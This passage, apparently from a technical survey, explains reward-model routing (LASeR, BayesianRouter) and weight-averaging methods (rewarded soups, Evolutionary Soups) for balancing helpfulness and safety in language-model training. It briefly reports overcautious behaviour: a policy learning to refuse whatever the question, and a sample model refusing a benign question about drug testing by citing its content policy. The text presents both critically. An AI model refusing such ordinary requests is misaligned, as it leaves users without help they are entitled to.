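The routers in the last two sections run every expert and then weight the results. This takes little compute when the experts are small layers on one shared model. But a pool of separate reward models can hold tens of billions of parameters, and running all of them on every response is slow. LASeR and BayesianRouter instead use one reward model at a time and learn during training which one to use. They get no direct feedback on whether they chose well, so both use the policy's own training loss as a substitute.

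### The bandit problem

The term "multi-armed bandit" comes from slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can play only one at a time. Each time, the gambler must choose between the machine that has paid best so far and a less familiar one that may pay better. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees information before each play that may help predict which machine will pay. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) explains the central difficulty, which is that the learner sees only the payout of the option it chose.

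Here each machine is a reward model, and the context is the prompt. ("Payout" below always means the bandit's reward, as opposed to the score that a reward model gives a response.) One common algorithm is LinUCB, which dates from 2010 and first served to recommend news articles. It gives each reward model k the value

cᵀθ_k + α · √(cᵀA_k⁻¹c)

and picks the highest. The vector c describes the context, and the first term is the predicted payout. The matrix A_k keeps track of the contexts in which the algorithm has already used reward model k, so the square root, which estimates the uncertainty of the prediction, shrinks with experience. The number α sets how much that uncertainty counts in a model's favour. After a payout p, the algorithm adds ccᵀ to A_k and p·c to a second record, b_k, then recalculates θ_k as A_k⁻¹b_k.

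To see the effect of α, suppose the context is always the number 1, with A starting at 1 and b at 0. One reward model has been picked 15 times, with an average bandit reward of 0.6, so its prediction is 0.56 and its uncertainty is 0.25. Another has been picked 3 times, with an average of 0.5, so its prediction is 0.38 and its uncertainty is 0.5. With α at 1, the second is picked, with a score of 0.88 against 0.81. With α at 0.5, the first is picked, with a score of 0.69 against 0.63.

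### How LASeR labels a batch

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) applied LinUCB to reward models. Its pool had four chat models from the RewardBench leaderboard, each with seven billion parameters: Zephyr, Qwen1.5, Eurus and OLMo. A response's score is the logarithm of the probability that the chat model gives it. This score falls with every extra word, so it tends to favour short answers. For the patient on blood thinners, it would probably help C, the bare referral, and hurt B, the qualified answer.

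Training on a batch of 16 prompts goes as follows:

1. The policy reads the prompts, and the average of its internal states at the last token of each prompt becomes the context.
2. LinUCB picks one reward model for the whole batch.
3. The policy writes 30 responses to each prompt. The chosen model scores them, and its ranking supplies ten preference pairs per prompt.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss. For reasoning tasks, a second loss also raises the probability of the preferred responses.
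5. The payout is the negative of the training loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 by comparison with past payouts.

The researchers repeat this over the whole dataset ten times. Before each pass, they reset DPO's reference model to the policy from the end of the previous pass.

LASeR can choose a reward model for each prompt if the batch size is one, but this was much slower and gave similar results. For WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the researchers filled each batch with prompts from a single category, such as coding or creative writing. The bandit therefore relied on a classifier that had already sorted the prompts, much as Meta's Mixture of Judges did.

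### What the bandit gains

The main test used Llama 3 8B, trained on three datasets with known correct answers: StrategyQA (commonsense questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions).

| Source of labels | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 80.41% | 69.43% | 65.66% | 71.83% |
| Average of the four scores | 82.96% | 70.94% | 67.04% | 73.65% |
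| Random reward model for each batch | 84.37% | 71.99% | 67.85% | 74.74% |
| Zephyr, the highest on the leaderboard | 84.29% | 73.16% | 67.15% | 74.87% |
| Qwen1.5, the best in hindsight | 84.79% | 73.07% | 67.53% | 75.13% |
| Pairs on which the four agree most | 84.03% | 73.85% | 68.35% | 75.41% |
| LASeR | 85.96% | 74.75% | 68.24% | 76.32% |

Averaging the four scores did worse than picking a model at random. This may be because raw scores from different models have different spreads, which creates the hidden weight described in an earlier section. Feng and colleagues found that averaging failed more badly on RewardBench 2. The average of the top two reward models on the leaderboard passed 87.4% of items, compared with 77.9% for the top ten and 51.5% for the top fifty.

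LASeR beat the agreement method by less than a point on average. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, LASeR still led except on MMLU, where the two were about level. On WildChat prompts, a GPT-4o judge preferred LASeR's answers to those from averaged scores in 72.7% of comparisons, and to those from Zephyr's labels in 56.3%. LASeR also trained about twice as fast as the averaging method, because only one reward model has to score the responses.

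It is less clear that LASeR gains by matching reward models to prompts. The researchers also tried Exp3, a bandit algorithm that ignores the prompt, and it averaged 76.4% on the same three datasets. Learning which reward models were better overall was apparently enough on each dataset. The prompt seems to matter more when the data are mixed. On WildChat, LASeR used Qwen1.5 for about half of the mathematics prompts, while for creative writing it used OLMo and Eurus about 20% more often than Qwen1.5. This fits the leaderboard, where Qwen1.5 is strong on reasoning and weak on chat.

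The four models often disagreed. Nguyen and colleagues took pairs of Llama 3's answers to MMLU questions and measured agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 for identical preferences and about 0.5 for unrelated ones. Qwen1.5 scored 0.77 with Zephyr, 0.58 with Eurus and 0.43 with OLMo. MMLU questions have correct answers, and OLMo was the weakest of the four at reasoning, so much of this disagreement probably comes from error rather than from different values. It makes sense for a router to learn to avoid OLMo on such questions.

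### BayesianRouter: human labels first

Wu and Lu (2026), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, criticize LASeR for using one reward model for each batch of 16 prompts, which may need different ones, and for starting with no information about any model's strengths. They also report that LASeR's LinUCB algorithm often collapses onto a single reward model after a few batches, probably because it has few observations of each model and the contexts are similar.

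This is hard to reconcile with LASeR's varied choices on WildChat, but the makeup of the batches may explain the difference. Averaging the internal states of 16 unrelated prompts gives similar results from one mixed batch to the next. When every batch comes from one category, the averages differ more, and the bandit can learn from those differences.

Wu and Lu's system, BayesianRouter, has two stages. The offline stage uses 50,402 preference pairs that already have labels, from the datasets HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench. Each reward model in the pool judges every pair, and the researchers record whether it agrees with the label. A small language model then reads the prompt and both responses and turns them into a vector h. Each reward model n has its own vector E_n, and the product of the two, s_n = h · E_n, estimates how reliable that model is on this pair. When model n matched the label and model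 m did not, the loss is

−log σ(s_n − s_m)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, now with the reward models as the competitors. A second loss trains the network to predict separately whether each model is right, so it can learn from pairs on which all the models agree.

The online stage runs during DPO training and chooses a reward model for each preference pair. It uses Thompson sampling, a bandit method that explores through random sampling instead of LinUCB's uncertainty bonus. For every reward model, the router keeps a normal distribution over possible weight vectors. It draws one vector from each distribution, multiplies it by h and picks the model with the highest result. A model that the router has little data on has a wide distribution, so its result is sometimes high enough to be picked. The bandit's reward is again based on the negative DPO loss, and the router uses it to update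 only the chosen model's distribution.

Each distribution starts centred on E_n, the estimate from the offline stage. Its initial variance is 0.02, and the assumed noise variance of the bandit rewards is 1, so for a vector h of length 1, the offline estimate counts as much as 50 bandit rewards on similar pairs.

The two stages use different scales, however. Offline scores have no fixed zero, because only their differences enter the loss, while online rewards lie between 0 and 1. If one reward model started at 3 and another at 2, fifty online rewards of 1 would lower the first model's score to 2, even if the second had never been selected. The router would then stop favoring the first model for reasons unrelated to its performance, though this may do little harm and the extra exploration could even help.

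### BayesianRouter's results

The pool had four small reward models, one built on each of the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families of language models. The first three columns below show the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy, as judged by GPT-4, so 50% means no improvement. The last two show accuracy.

| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
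|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reward model for each pair | 58.39% | 52.50% | 61.20% | 73.46% | 56.07% |
| Llama-based reward model | 61.86% | 56.25% | 64.80% | 74.22% | 57.03% |
| Qwen-based reward model | 60.37% | 52.50% | 62.00% | 74.53% | 56.28% |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.75% | 53.75% | 63.40% | 74.22% | 56.71% |
| LASeR | 60.50% | 51.25% | 62.40% | 74.00% | 56.35% |
| BayesianRouter, offline stage only | 61.61% | 57.50% | 64.40% | 74.68% | 56.85% |
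| BayesianRouter, online stage only | 60.99% | 53.75% | 63.20% | 74.37% | 56.64% |
| BayesianRouter | 63.23% | 58.75% | 66.20% | 75.66% | 57.39% |

BayesianRouter beats the best single reward model on all five tests, but by small margins. It leads by 11 prompts out of 805 on AlpacaEval 2 and by two out of 80 on MT-Bench. Any one of these leads could be luck, but leading on all five is more persuasive. The result is also more persuasive because the comparison favours the single models, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to pick.

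LASeR did worse here than the Llama-based model alone on every test, whereas in its own paper it beat every individual model. The offline stage alone did better than the online stage alone throughout, so the human labels seem more useful to the router than the training loss. Both help, but how they are combined matters. When Wu and Lu took a weighted average of the two stages' outputs, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 61.12%.

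### One right label for each pair

The offline stage assumes that each pair has one correct label. It treats a reward model that disagrees with the label as wrong, and the router learns to avoid that model on similar pairs. This makes sense when the disagreement comes from error, but the same rule applies to A and C, the direct answer and the bare referral, where the disagreement is about values.

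Suppose the offline data contain many pairs like A against C, and annotators prefer A in 60% of them. The helpfulness model then counts as reliable 60% of the time and the safety model 40%. On pairs where exactly one of them matches the label, the loss is lowest when the helpfulness model's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With the initial variance of 0.02, and h again of length 1, the router's first random draws favour the helpfulness model about 98% of the time, although annotators prefer A in only 60% of pairs. Without the online stage, the router would choose the helpfulness model every time.

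ArmoRM's gate also followed the majority, but it could settle on a weight close to one half when opinion was divided. Hard routing can't divide the weight on a single pair, and mixing the labels over many pairs doesn't lead to B either. The helpfulness model ranks A above B above C, and the safety model ranks them in reverse. If the router uses the helpfulness model for a share p of such pairs, every comparison favours the more helpful answer with probability p. Training then favours A when p is above one half and C when it is below, with B second in both cases.

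### Labels that are easy to fit

During training there are no human labels for the policy's new responses, so both systems fall back on the DPO loss. The consequences follow from the formula. Let m be the policy's lean towards A, meaning the amount by which training has already raised A's log-probability relative to C's since the reference model, multiplied by DPO's β. A label for A then costs −log σ(m), and a label for C costs −log σ(−m):

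| Lean towards A | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The two losses always differ by m, so a reward model gets a higher bandit reward for agreeing with the policy, whichever answer is better. If the first few batches use the helpfulness model, the policy moves towards A. Labels that prefer A then produce a lower loss, which raises the helpfulness model's bandit reward, and it is chosen more often. If the safety model had been used first, the same process could have led to C. This is an inference from the formulas, and neither paper tests it on a conflict between values.

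The strength of the loop depends on the details of each system. LASeR resets the reference model before each pass, which sets the lean back to zero. BayesianRouter normally keeps the original reference, so the lean can build up over the whole run. LASeR also calculates the bandit's reward after the policy has trained on the batch, which slightly favors labels that the policy learns quickly. On reasoning tasks, LASeR's second loss is low whenever the policy already finds the preferred response likely, and resetting the reference model does not remove this effect.

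Nguyen and colleagues defend the loss as a signal of quality. A low loss means a wide margin between the preferred and rejected responses, which they take as evidence that the reward model's rankings were informative and consistent. They add that the policy can already distinguish good responses from bad ones to some extent because of its supervised training. On RewardBench pairs, Llama 3 8B gave the better response a slightly higher probability more often than not.

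That last point matters less than it seems to. The DPO loss subtracts the reference model's probabilities from the policy's, so any preference the two share cancels out. The remaining preference is what the policy has learned from the reward models' labels since the reference was set.

The experimental evidence is more favourable to the training loss as a signal. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a bandit reward based on whether the preferred answer was correct and the rejected one wrong. Average accuracy on the reasoning datasets was 73.9% with this reward, compared with 76.2% with the training loss. This is strange, because even choosing reward models at random did better than 73.9%. The correctness-based reward may have given the bandit too little information, since it was zero whenever both answers were right or both were wrong.

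Wu and Lu measured label quality directly. They replayed 2,939 pairs with known labels from RewardBench 2 and counted how often the router chose a reward model that labeled the pair correctly. They had removed pairs that all four models got wrong, so a perfect router would score 100%.

| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Random reward model | 84.48% |
| LASeR | 85.54% |
| Online stage only | 85.68% |
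| Online stage only, payout compared across all four models | 87.72% |
| Llama-based reward model alone | 87.65% |
| Offline stage only | 87.92% |
| Both stages | 88.23% |

The router's usual reward alone improves on random choice by 1.2 points, or about 35 pairs. In the fourth row, the router's reward is 1 if the chosen model's loss is no higher than the four-model average, and 0 otherwise. A pair has only two possible labels, so unless the models all agree, this reward is 1 exactly when the chosen model agrees with the policy. A router trained only to agree with the policy did about as well as the best single model.

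So on these pairs the policy usually prefers the correct response, presumably because most of the labels it learned from were correct. This is decent support for using the loss to settle disagreements caused by error, but when the disagreement is about values, the policy's preference shows only which value the earlier labels favored.

Wu and Lu acknowledge that the signal may favour "easy" reward models. They reply that an easy but poor model can keep the loss low only on a narrow range of responses, which the policy soon leaves as it explores. They also argue that good reward models are more consistent, so the policy can fit their labels with less loss over time. But a bad reward model can also be consistent. For example, if a safety model always scores refusals higher, its labels are very easy to learn, and the policy can keep refusing whatever the question.

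Both systems also assume that the feedback they get for choosing a reward model comes from a fixed source. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) points out that this assumption fails when whatever produces the feedback is still being trained, because the best choice can change from one stage to the next. The paper studies selection among learning agents, where a standard upper-confidence method did poorly, but the same problem applies to selecting reward models. The update rules of LASeR and BayesianRouter never discard old feedback, so a reward model that was useful to a weak early policy keeps the credit after the policy has improved.

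### What the average hides

On the RewardBench 2 pairs, the offline router was right 87.92% of the time, compared with 87.65% for the best single reward model, which works out to a difference of eight pairs. On held-out pairs from HelpSteer3, one of the router's training datasets, it scored 90.31%, nearly nine points above the best single model. Most of its advantage therefore did not transfer to unfamiliar data.

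The results by category look different. The pair counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Category | Pairs | Offline router | Llama-based model | Best model for the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 957 | 84.85% | 84.33% | 84.33% (Llama) |
| Precise instructions | 282 | 65.60% | 68.44% | 70.92% (Qwen) |
| Mathematics | 372 | 86.83% | 81.18% | 90.05% (Qwen) |
| Safety | 1,000 | 96.20% | 96.00% | 97.60% (Gemma) |
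| Focus (staying on topic) | 328 | 92.07% | 95.73% | 95.73% (Llama) |
| All | 2,939 | 87.92% | 87.65% | 89.55% |

Compared with the Llama-based model, the router got 21 more pairs right on mathematics but 20 fewer on precise instructions and focus combined. On precise instructions, it did slightly worse than random choice, which scored 65.96%. On safety, it made 38 mistakes, while the Gemma-based model made 24. A fixed rule that sent each category to its best model would have been right on 89.55% of all pairs, but writing that rule would have required seeing the results first.

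Whether the 14 extra mistakes matter depends on what they are. RewardBench 2's safety items give credit for declining, so the Gemma-based model may be more cautious rather than better at judging danger. Either way, a developer who saw only the overall figure would conclude that the router did slightly better on every kind of pair.

The same pattern appears, more weakly, in Feng and colleagues' system, where a language model chooses among 50 reward models. With GPT-5.1 choosing, the system scored much higher than the best single model on mathematics and precise instructions, but on safety it scored 96.2% against 97.1%, a loss of one item in about a hundred. Even a perfect choice among the 50 models would only have equalled the best single model on safety, so routing could not have improved accuracy there.

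### Leanings from the base model

Accuracy tables also miss differences that the benchmarks don't test. In January 2026, Christian, Thompson and colleagues showed in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models keep some of the values of the language models they start from.

They tested ten leading reward models, including ArmoRM, on 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency (a person's own goals), such as "success", and with communion (relationships with others), such as "love" and "friends". Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. As expected, the pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, and they also appeared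 in the probabilities that the underlying Llama and Gemma models gave to the same words before any reward training.

To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With around 100,000 pairs, it mostly disappeared. But reward models built on Qwen leaned even more towards communion than Gemma's, and their gap with Llama's remained at the largest amount of data tested.

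Another developer's GRM series showed a striking gap between its Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models after training on more than 630,000 preferences. The training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may preserve the base model's leanings too.

Wu and Lu's pool includes a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model from this same series, and both were among the ten that Christian and colleagues tested. When BayesianRouter switches from one to the other, it may also switch from a reward model that favours agency to one that favours communion. Developers often want reward models built on different base models because their mistakes are less likely to coincide. But the values behind the labels can then change from one pair to the next, depending on which model the router picks, and the router is trained only on accuracy and loss.

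The effect on real answers is uncertain. An agency-leaning reward model might favour an answer that lets the patient on blood thinners make an informed decision, but rankings of single words can't show whether it would. Christian and colleagues note that earlier work found similar patterns in responses of up to nine tokens, but useful medical advice is far longer.

The base model could also affect the router's choice more directly. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a bandit might wrongly favour a reward model built on the same language model as the policy, since language models tend to prefer their own output. This seems likely when the bandit's feedback is training loss, because such a reward model would often pick responses that the policy learns easily. Wu and Lu trained a Llama-based policy with a Llama-based reward model in the pool. One of LASeR's additional experiments trained Qwen2.5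 32B with a pool that included a judge built on the same model. Neither paper separates this effect from real differences in quality.

### Who chooses the pool

Both systems are meant to save developers from deciding which reward model suits which task. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that users take a pool of models from a leaderboard. They found that adding up to four weaker models barely changed accuracy, so a poor choice does little damage on tasks with right answers. Replacing two of the models so that the pool contained the best one in each RewardBench category, including safety, also made little difference. The judge preferred LASeR's answers to those from the best single model in 56.3% of comparisons, the same as before.

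But the pool limits which values can have any influence. If no reward model in it scores A lower for being dangerous, the router can't learn to avoid A. Leaderboard rank is a poor guide to choosing the pool, because Christian and colleagues' ten models all ranked well and still differed in their leanings.

Feng and colleagues' system makes even this choice for the developer. If its pool lacks a suitable reward model, a language model searches the public repository Hugging Face, reads the model descriptions and adds a reward model with fewer than ten billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that someone could exploit this by writing a misleading description. A description may also state a model's accuracy correctly but omit whose preferences the model learned.

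Nguyen and colleagues state in their limitations section that LASeR does not address safety, fairness or bias when it selects a reward model, and does not consider trade-offs between safety and effectiveness on the task. They suggest that a classifier for harmful content could be added to the pool as another reward model. The bandit could then select it, but the bandit's reward would still depend on how easily the policy fits the classifier's labels. On a question like the patient's, the bandit might select the classifier only rarely, because the policy had already learned to answer directly.

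To ensure the classifier is used, a developer could require it for certain prompts, which would bring back a written rule like Llama 2's safety tag. The developer could also run every reward model in the pool on a small random sample of pairs and record the disagreements. Both systems normally consult only one reward model per pair, so they need little compute, but the training data doesn't record conflicts between helpfulness and safety.

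## Rewarded soups: trade-offs set by mixing model weights

Most of the methods so far require retraining the policy to change the balance between helpfulness and safety. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed making that choice after training. They train one copy of the policy for each reward, then average the copies' weights. Shifting the average towards one copy changes the trade-off without further training.

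Rewarded soups averages model parameters, the billions of values that training adjusts. Researchers also call these parameters "weights", but they are different from the weights a developer puts on each reward.

### One copy for each reward

The method has three steps:

1. Start from one pre-trained model. For each reward Rᵢ, train a separate copy, which ends up with parameters θᵢ.
2. Choose coefficients λᵢ that are never negative and sum to one, and calculate θ = Σ λᵢθᵢ. To find good coefficients, try many sets and keep the one that scores highest on validation samples.
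3. Use the averaged model, the "soup", like any other. It is as large and as fast as a single copy.

The usual alternative is to train on a weighted sum of rewards, Σ μᵢRᵢ, with a separate run for every weighting μ that someone might want. Small changes in the weighting can change the result a lot, so a developer may need many runs, whereas a soup for two rewards needs only two.

### Two working hypotheses

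Rame and colleagues say openly that the method rests on two working hypotheses. The first, linear mode connectivity, is that for every reward R_k and every set of coefficients

R_k(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢR_k(θᵢ)

In words, a soup scores at least as high on each reward as the average of the specialists' scores, weighted in the same proportions. If one specialist has an average safety score of 0.2 and the other 0.9, an equal soup should score at least 0.55. This is a weak bound. For the patient on blood thinners, giving the direct answer (A) half the time and the bare referral (C) the other half would meet it exactly, without ever producing the qualified answer (B).

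The second hypothesis is that the set of all soups, {Σ λᵢθᵢ}, covers the Pareto front, so that each outcome on the front can be produced by some choice of coefficients. The front here means the best outcomes that the same fine-tuning procedure could reach, since nobody knows the best outcomes possible. If the hypothesis holds and a user's preferences are a weighted sum of the training rewards, some soup is the best model for that user. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums can't express every preference.

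Both hypotheses depend on the shared start. Copies of one pre-trained model stay close during fine-tuning, while networks trained from scratch can end up far apart, and averaging the weights of those networks does not work. Over a short distance, a reward is roughly a quadratic function of the parameters, which falls smoothly on all sides of its best point. Rame and colleagues prove a limit on how far the best soup can fall short of the best possible model for two quadratic rewards whose curvatures line up along the same directions.

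The limit on the shortfall depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction. At equal weights, if the gap between the specialists is the same on both rewards, the shortfall is zero when M is 1, at most 2.8% of that gap when M is 2, and at most 17% when M is 10. Real rewards aren't quadratic, so this explains why soups might work but doesn't guarantee it. Longer training could also move the copies too far apart, but the soups still worked when training was twice as long.

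### Tests on LLaMA-7B

The main language experiments used an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model from 2023. Rame and colleagues trained a preference adapter, a small set of added parameters, for each reward instead of retraining the whole model.

For one-sentence summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy. The researchers moved the coefficient from 0 to 1, plotted the scores, and compared the resulting front with one from retraining at several weightings. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better:

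| Data | Rewarded soups | Retraining for each weighting |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Retraining produced about 7% less area than the soups on news, and the soups were ahead by less than 1% on Reddit. This is a very good result for the soups, which took two training runs.

These objectives are easy to combine, though, since Lee and colleagues found that scorers of this kind were nearly unrelated on Reddit summaries. In the test with four rewards, Rame and colleagues averaged four adapters equally for an assistant task and found that the soup balanced all four rewards. This test was even easier, because all four reward models scored whether an answer was adequate and differed only in architecture and training. Conflicts among them therefore come mostly from error, which averaging is a sensible way to reduce.

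*Rewarded soups* also tests objectives that conflict more strongly. One experiment used three copies of a model that locates objects in images, one trained for small objects, one for medium and one for large. Training for small objects made the model worse at large ones, and an equal average of the three copies only matched the starting model's performance. Retraining on all three rewards at once did no better. In image generation, adding a reward that conflicted with image quality made the results worse. The paper predicts that soups will do less well with fully opposed rewards, because the specialists' weights move further apart and the curvatures differ more.

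### The patient and the soup

Rame and colleagues also show that when the specialists' parameters are close, the soup's outputs are roughly the average of the specialists' outputs. For a language model, these outputs are log-probabilities, up to a constant. We can combine this with the formula behind DPO, in which a policy trained on a score r gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β). Averaging the logarithms of a helpfulness policy and a safety policy gives

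π₀(y|x) · exp([λ_h · r_h + λ_s · r_s]/β)

A soup approximates the policy that training on the weighted sum of rewards would produce, without doing that training. Matching that policy exactly would require averaging the models' log-probabilities for whole responses, whereas a soup averages their parameters and generates one token at a time.

Suppose the original model finds the patient's three answers equally likely, and β is 0.1. With the invented scores from before, the formula gives:

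| Coefficient on the safety copy | A, direct | B, qualified | C, referral only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.26 | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 14% | 81% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

Neither specialist gives B more than 3% of the time, but the equal soup gives it 28% of the time, because each specialist assigns B a higher probability than the other's most likely answer. Still, more than a third of patients get the risky answer, and as many get a bare referral, which offers almost no help. The soup's answers are also sensitive to the mixing weight near the middle of its range, where moving it from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the share of bare referrals from 36% to 81%.

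### Who turns the dial

Rame and colleagues argue that choosing the weighting after training is fairer and more transparent, and takes less compute. Engineers who fix the weighting beforehand have to guess its effects, and they make the decision instead of the people it affects. The preferences behind the rewards often come from a few crowdworkers, mostly in the US, and undocumented engineering choices add further bias. With a soup, the people affected can compare finished models before they decide, and if their preferences change, only the coefficients have to change. Rame and colleagues admit that personal models could reinforce people's biases, and they favor limits on personalisation.

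Being able to compare finished models is a strong argument for rewarded soups. A developer who sets a safety weight of 0.7 before training doesn't know what the patient will be told, but one choosing among soups can put the patient's question to eleven of them and read the answers. A published mixing coefficient is also as easy to dispute as Llama 2's threshold of 0.15.

However, the method as written doesn't let a user set the trade-off directly. It keeps the coefficients that maximise "the user's reward" on validation samples, so someone has to define that reward first. If an engineer defines it as half helpfulness and half safety, the weighting is still fixed, only at a later step. In the language experiments, the researchers plotted the whole range of coefficients, and no user chose among them.

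The best coefficient depends on the validation prompts as much as on the reward. Suppose the best safety coefficient is 0.2 for ordinary prompts and 0.8 for risky ones, and the reward falls equally fast on either side of each. The best single coefficient is 0.5 if the validation set has equal numbers of both, and 0.26 if it has nine ordinary prompts for every risky one. According to the table above, moving from 0.5 to 0.26 raises the share of patients who get the direct answer from 36% to 83%, with the same reward. A developer who publishes the coefficient should therefore also publish the mix of validation prompts.

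### Whether 0.5 means equal regard

A coefficient of 0.5 averages the two models' parameters equally, but this doesn't guarantee that both objectives get equal weight. How far each model's parameters move from their shared initialization depends on the scale of its reward, so an equal-weight soup is as sensitive to reward scale as a weighted sum of the rewards.

Rame and colleagues' own analysis gives another reason. In the simplest quadratic case, the best soup for a user who puts weight μᵢ on reward i has coefficients

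λᵢ ∝ μᵢηᵢ

where ηᵢ is the curvature of that reward. If safety falls off three times as fast as helpfulness when the parameters move away from its optimum, a user who weights both equally needs a safety coefficient of 0.75. An equal soup would lose 0.75 on safety and 0.25 on helpfulness, in units where the squared distance between the copies is 1. At 0.75, the losses are about 0.19 and 0.56, and their total falls from 1 to 0.75.

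Setting λ equal to μ came close to the best result when Rame and colleagues tested image captioning with two standard measures of overlap with human captions. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap for language models. They tried many coefficients on each prompt, kept the best one for that prompt, and compared the result with λ = μ. With helpfulness and safety weighted equally, choosing the best coefficient for each prompt raised the weighted score by 12.4%. The largest gain on any task was 24.7%, for summaries.

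Some of this gain is unrelated to trade-offs, because choosing the best of many answers after seeing their scores always helps. Even with all the weight on one objective, the gain was 6.4% for helpfulness and 1.5% for safety. The additional gain at equal weights is good evidence that different prompts need different coefficients, but the full 12.4% overstates the benefit of varying them.

### A gate at every layer

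Kong and colleagues' answer, published in August 2026, is to let a gate set the coefficients. They train one preference adapter per objective on a shared base model, as before, and then freeze the adapters. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in the LLaMA 2 model they used. In each layer, a small network reads the current internal state h and outputs coefficients λᵢ that sum to one. The layer's output is

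FFN(h) + Σ λᵢ(h) · Δᵢ(h)

where FFN is the layer's original computation and Δᵢ is the change that adapter i makes to it. The gate can set a coefficient to exactly 0 or 1, so it can also turn an adapter off.

Training the gate on a weighted sum of rewards would miss answers like B, which a weighted sum never ranks first. Kong and colleagues evolve a population of gates instead:

1. Start with 20 random gates, or 40 for three objectives.
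2. Combine the parameters of pairs of gates and add random noise to produce new ones.
3. Score all the gates on a fresh set of prompts, keeping each objective's score separate.
4. Discard every gate that another one matches or beats on all objectives and clearly beats on at least one.
5. From the rest, keep the gates that together cover the largest area of outcomes, and repeat.

The result is a collection of gates with different trade-offs. A user states a preference μ, and a formula picks the gate whose average scores suit it best. Choosing the formula is also a value choice. A weighted sum picks the gate with the highest total. Tchebyshev utility, the alternative that Kong and colleagues offer, picks the gate whose largest weighted shortfall from the ideal is smallest. On the patient's scores, with equal weights and an ideal of 0.9 on both, the largest shortfall is 0.2 for B and 0.35 for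 A and C, so the Tchebyshev rule would pick B, as the worse-score rule did.

### What the theorem proves

Kong and colleagues prove that gates of this kind can reach outcomes that fixed coefficients can't. For example, suppose that raising the safety coefficient from 0 to 1 lowers helpfulness linearly from 0.9 to 0.3 on both a holiday question and a dangerous question. Suppose also that safety stays at 0.9 on the holiday question but rises linearly from 0.1 to 0.9 on the dangerous one. A fixed coefficient of 0.5 then averages 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety. A gate that uses 0 on the holiday question and 1 on the dangerous one also averages 0.6 for helpfulness, but 0.9 for safety.

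The theorem also covers gates whose coefficients depend on the prompt but are the same in every layer. It assumes that the internal state contains everything needed to choose the best coefficients, and that the best coefficients change smoothly with that state and differ between prompts and between layers. Under these assumptions, there is a layer-by-layer gate that no simpler gate beats on every objective. A simpler gate could still beat it on one objective, and evolutionary search might not find it.

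The experiments compared Evolutionary Soups with rewarded soups and with retraining for each weighting. The first number in each cell is the average weighted score, where higher is better, and the second is the average Tchebyshev shortfall, where lower is better:

| Method | Helpfulness and safety | Harmlessness, helpfulness and humour | Three qualities of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.75 / 0.19 | 0.70 / 0.17 | 0.66 / 0.20 |
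| Retraining for each weighting | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.75 / 0.16 | 0.66 / 0.27 |
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.78 / 0.14 | 0.73 / 0.15 | 0.73 / 0.16 |

On helpfulness and safety, Evolutionary Soups did better than rewarded soups when the preference was balanced, scoring 0.61 against 0.52 at equal weights. With all the weight on one objective, the two were about level. The comparison somewhat favours Evolutionary Soups, the newer method, because the researchers picked its best gate for each preference but set λ = μ for rewarded soups. With all the weight on safety, retraining scored only 0.65 while both soups scored 0.96, so that training run had probably failed.

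The advantage of using separate coefficients in each layer also varies by model. On LLaMA 2, using one set of coefficients per prompt instead lowered the average weighted score from 0.776 to 0.750. On Qwen2, the score fell only from 0.806 to 0.804, although the front still covered slightly less area. The search for gates also takes a lot of compute. It took 350 GPU-hours over the three tasks, on top of 152 for the adapters, compared with 944 for retraining.

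### From a dial to a router

A rewarded soup applies one coefficient to every prompt, and anyone can read it, whereas the gate in Evolutionary Soups sets new coefficients for every token in every layer. For a 200-token answer from LLaMA 2, that makes 6,400 sets. Evolutionary Soups uses the user's preference only to choose a gate, based on average scores over many prompts, and not as an input to the gate.

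A preference of 0.5 therefore does little to determine how carefully the patient's question is answered. One gate might produce careful answers to every medical question. Another might produce blunt medical advice and make up for it by refusing harmless questions about politics. If their average scores are the same, the formula ranks them equally. Average limits on harm have the same problem, but here a learned router decides which prompts get the caution.

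The published sample answers make the gate's effect look more predictable than it is. They show a helpful, a balanced and a cautious answer to each of several prompts, but Kong and colleagues picked the gates separately for each prompt, whereas a real user would have one gate for all of them. Some of the cautious answers are also plainly unhelpful. With one gate, the model refused to answer "Do you know much about drug testing?", citing the content policy.

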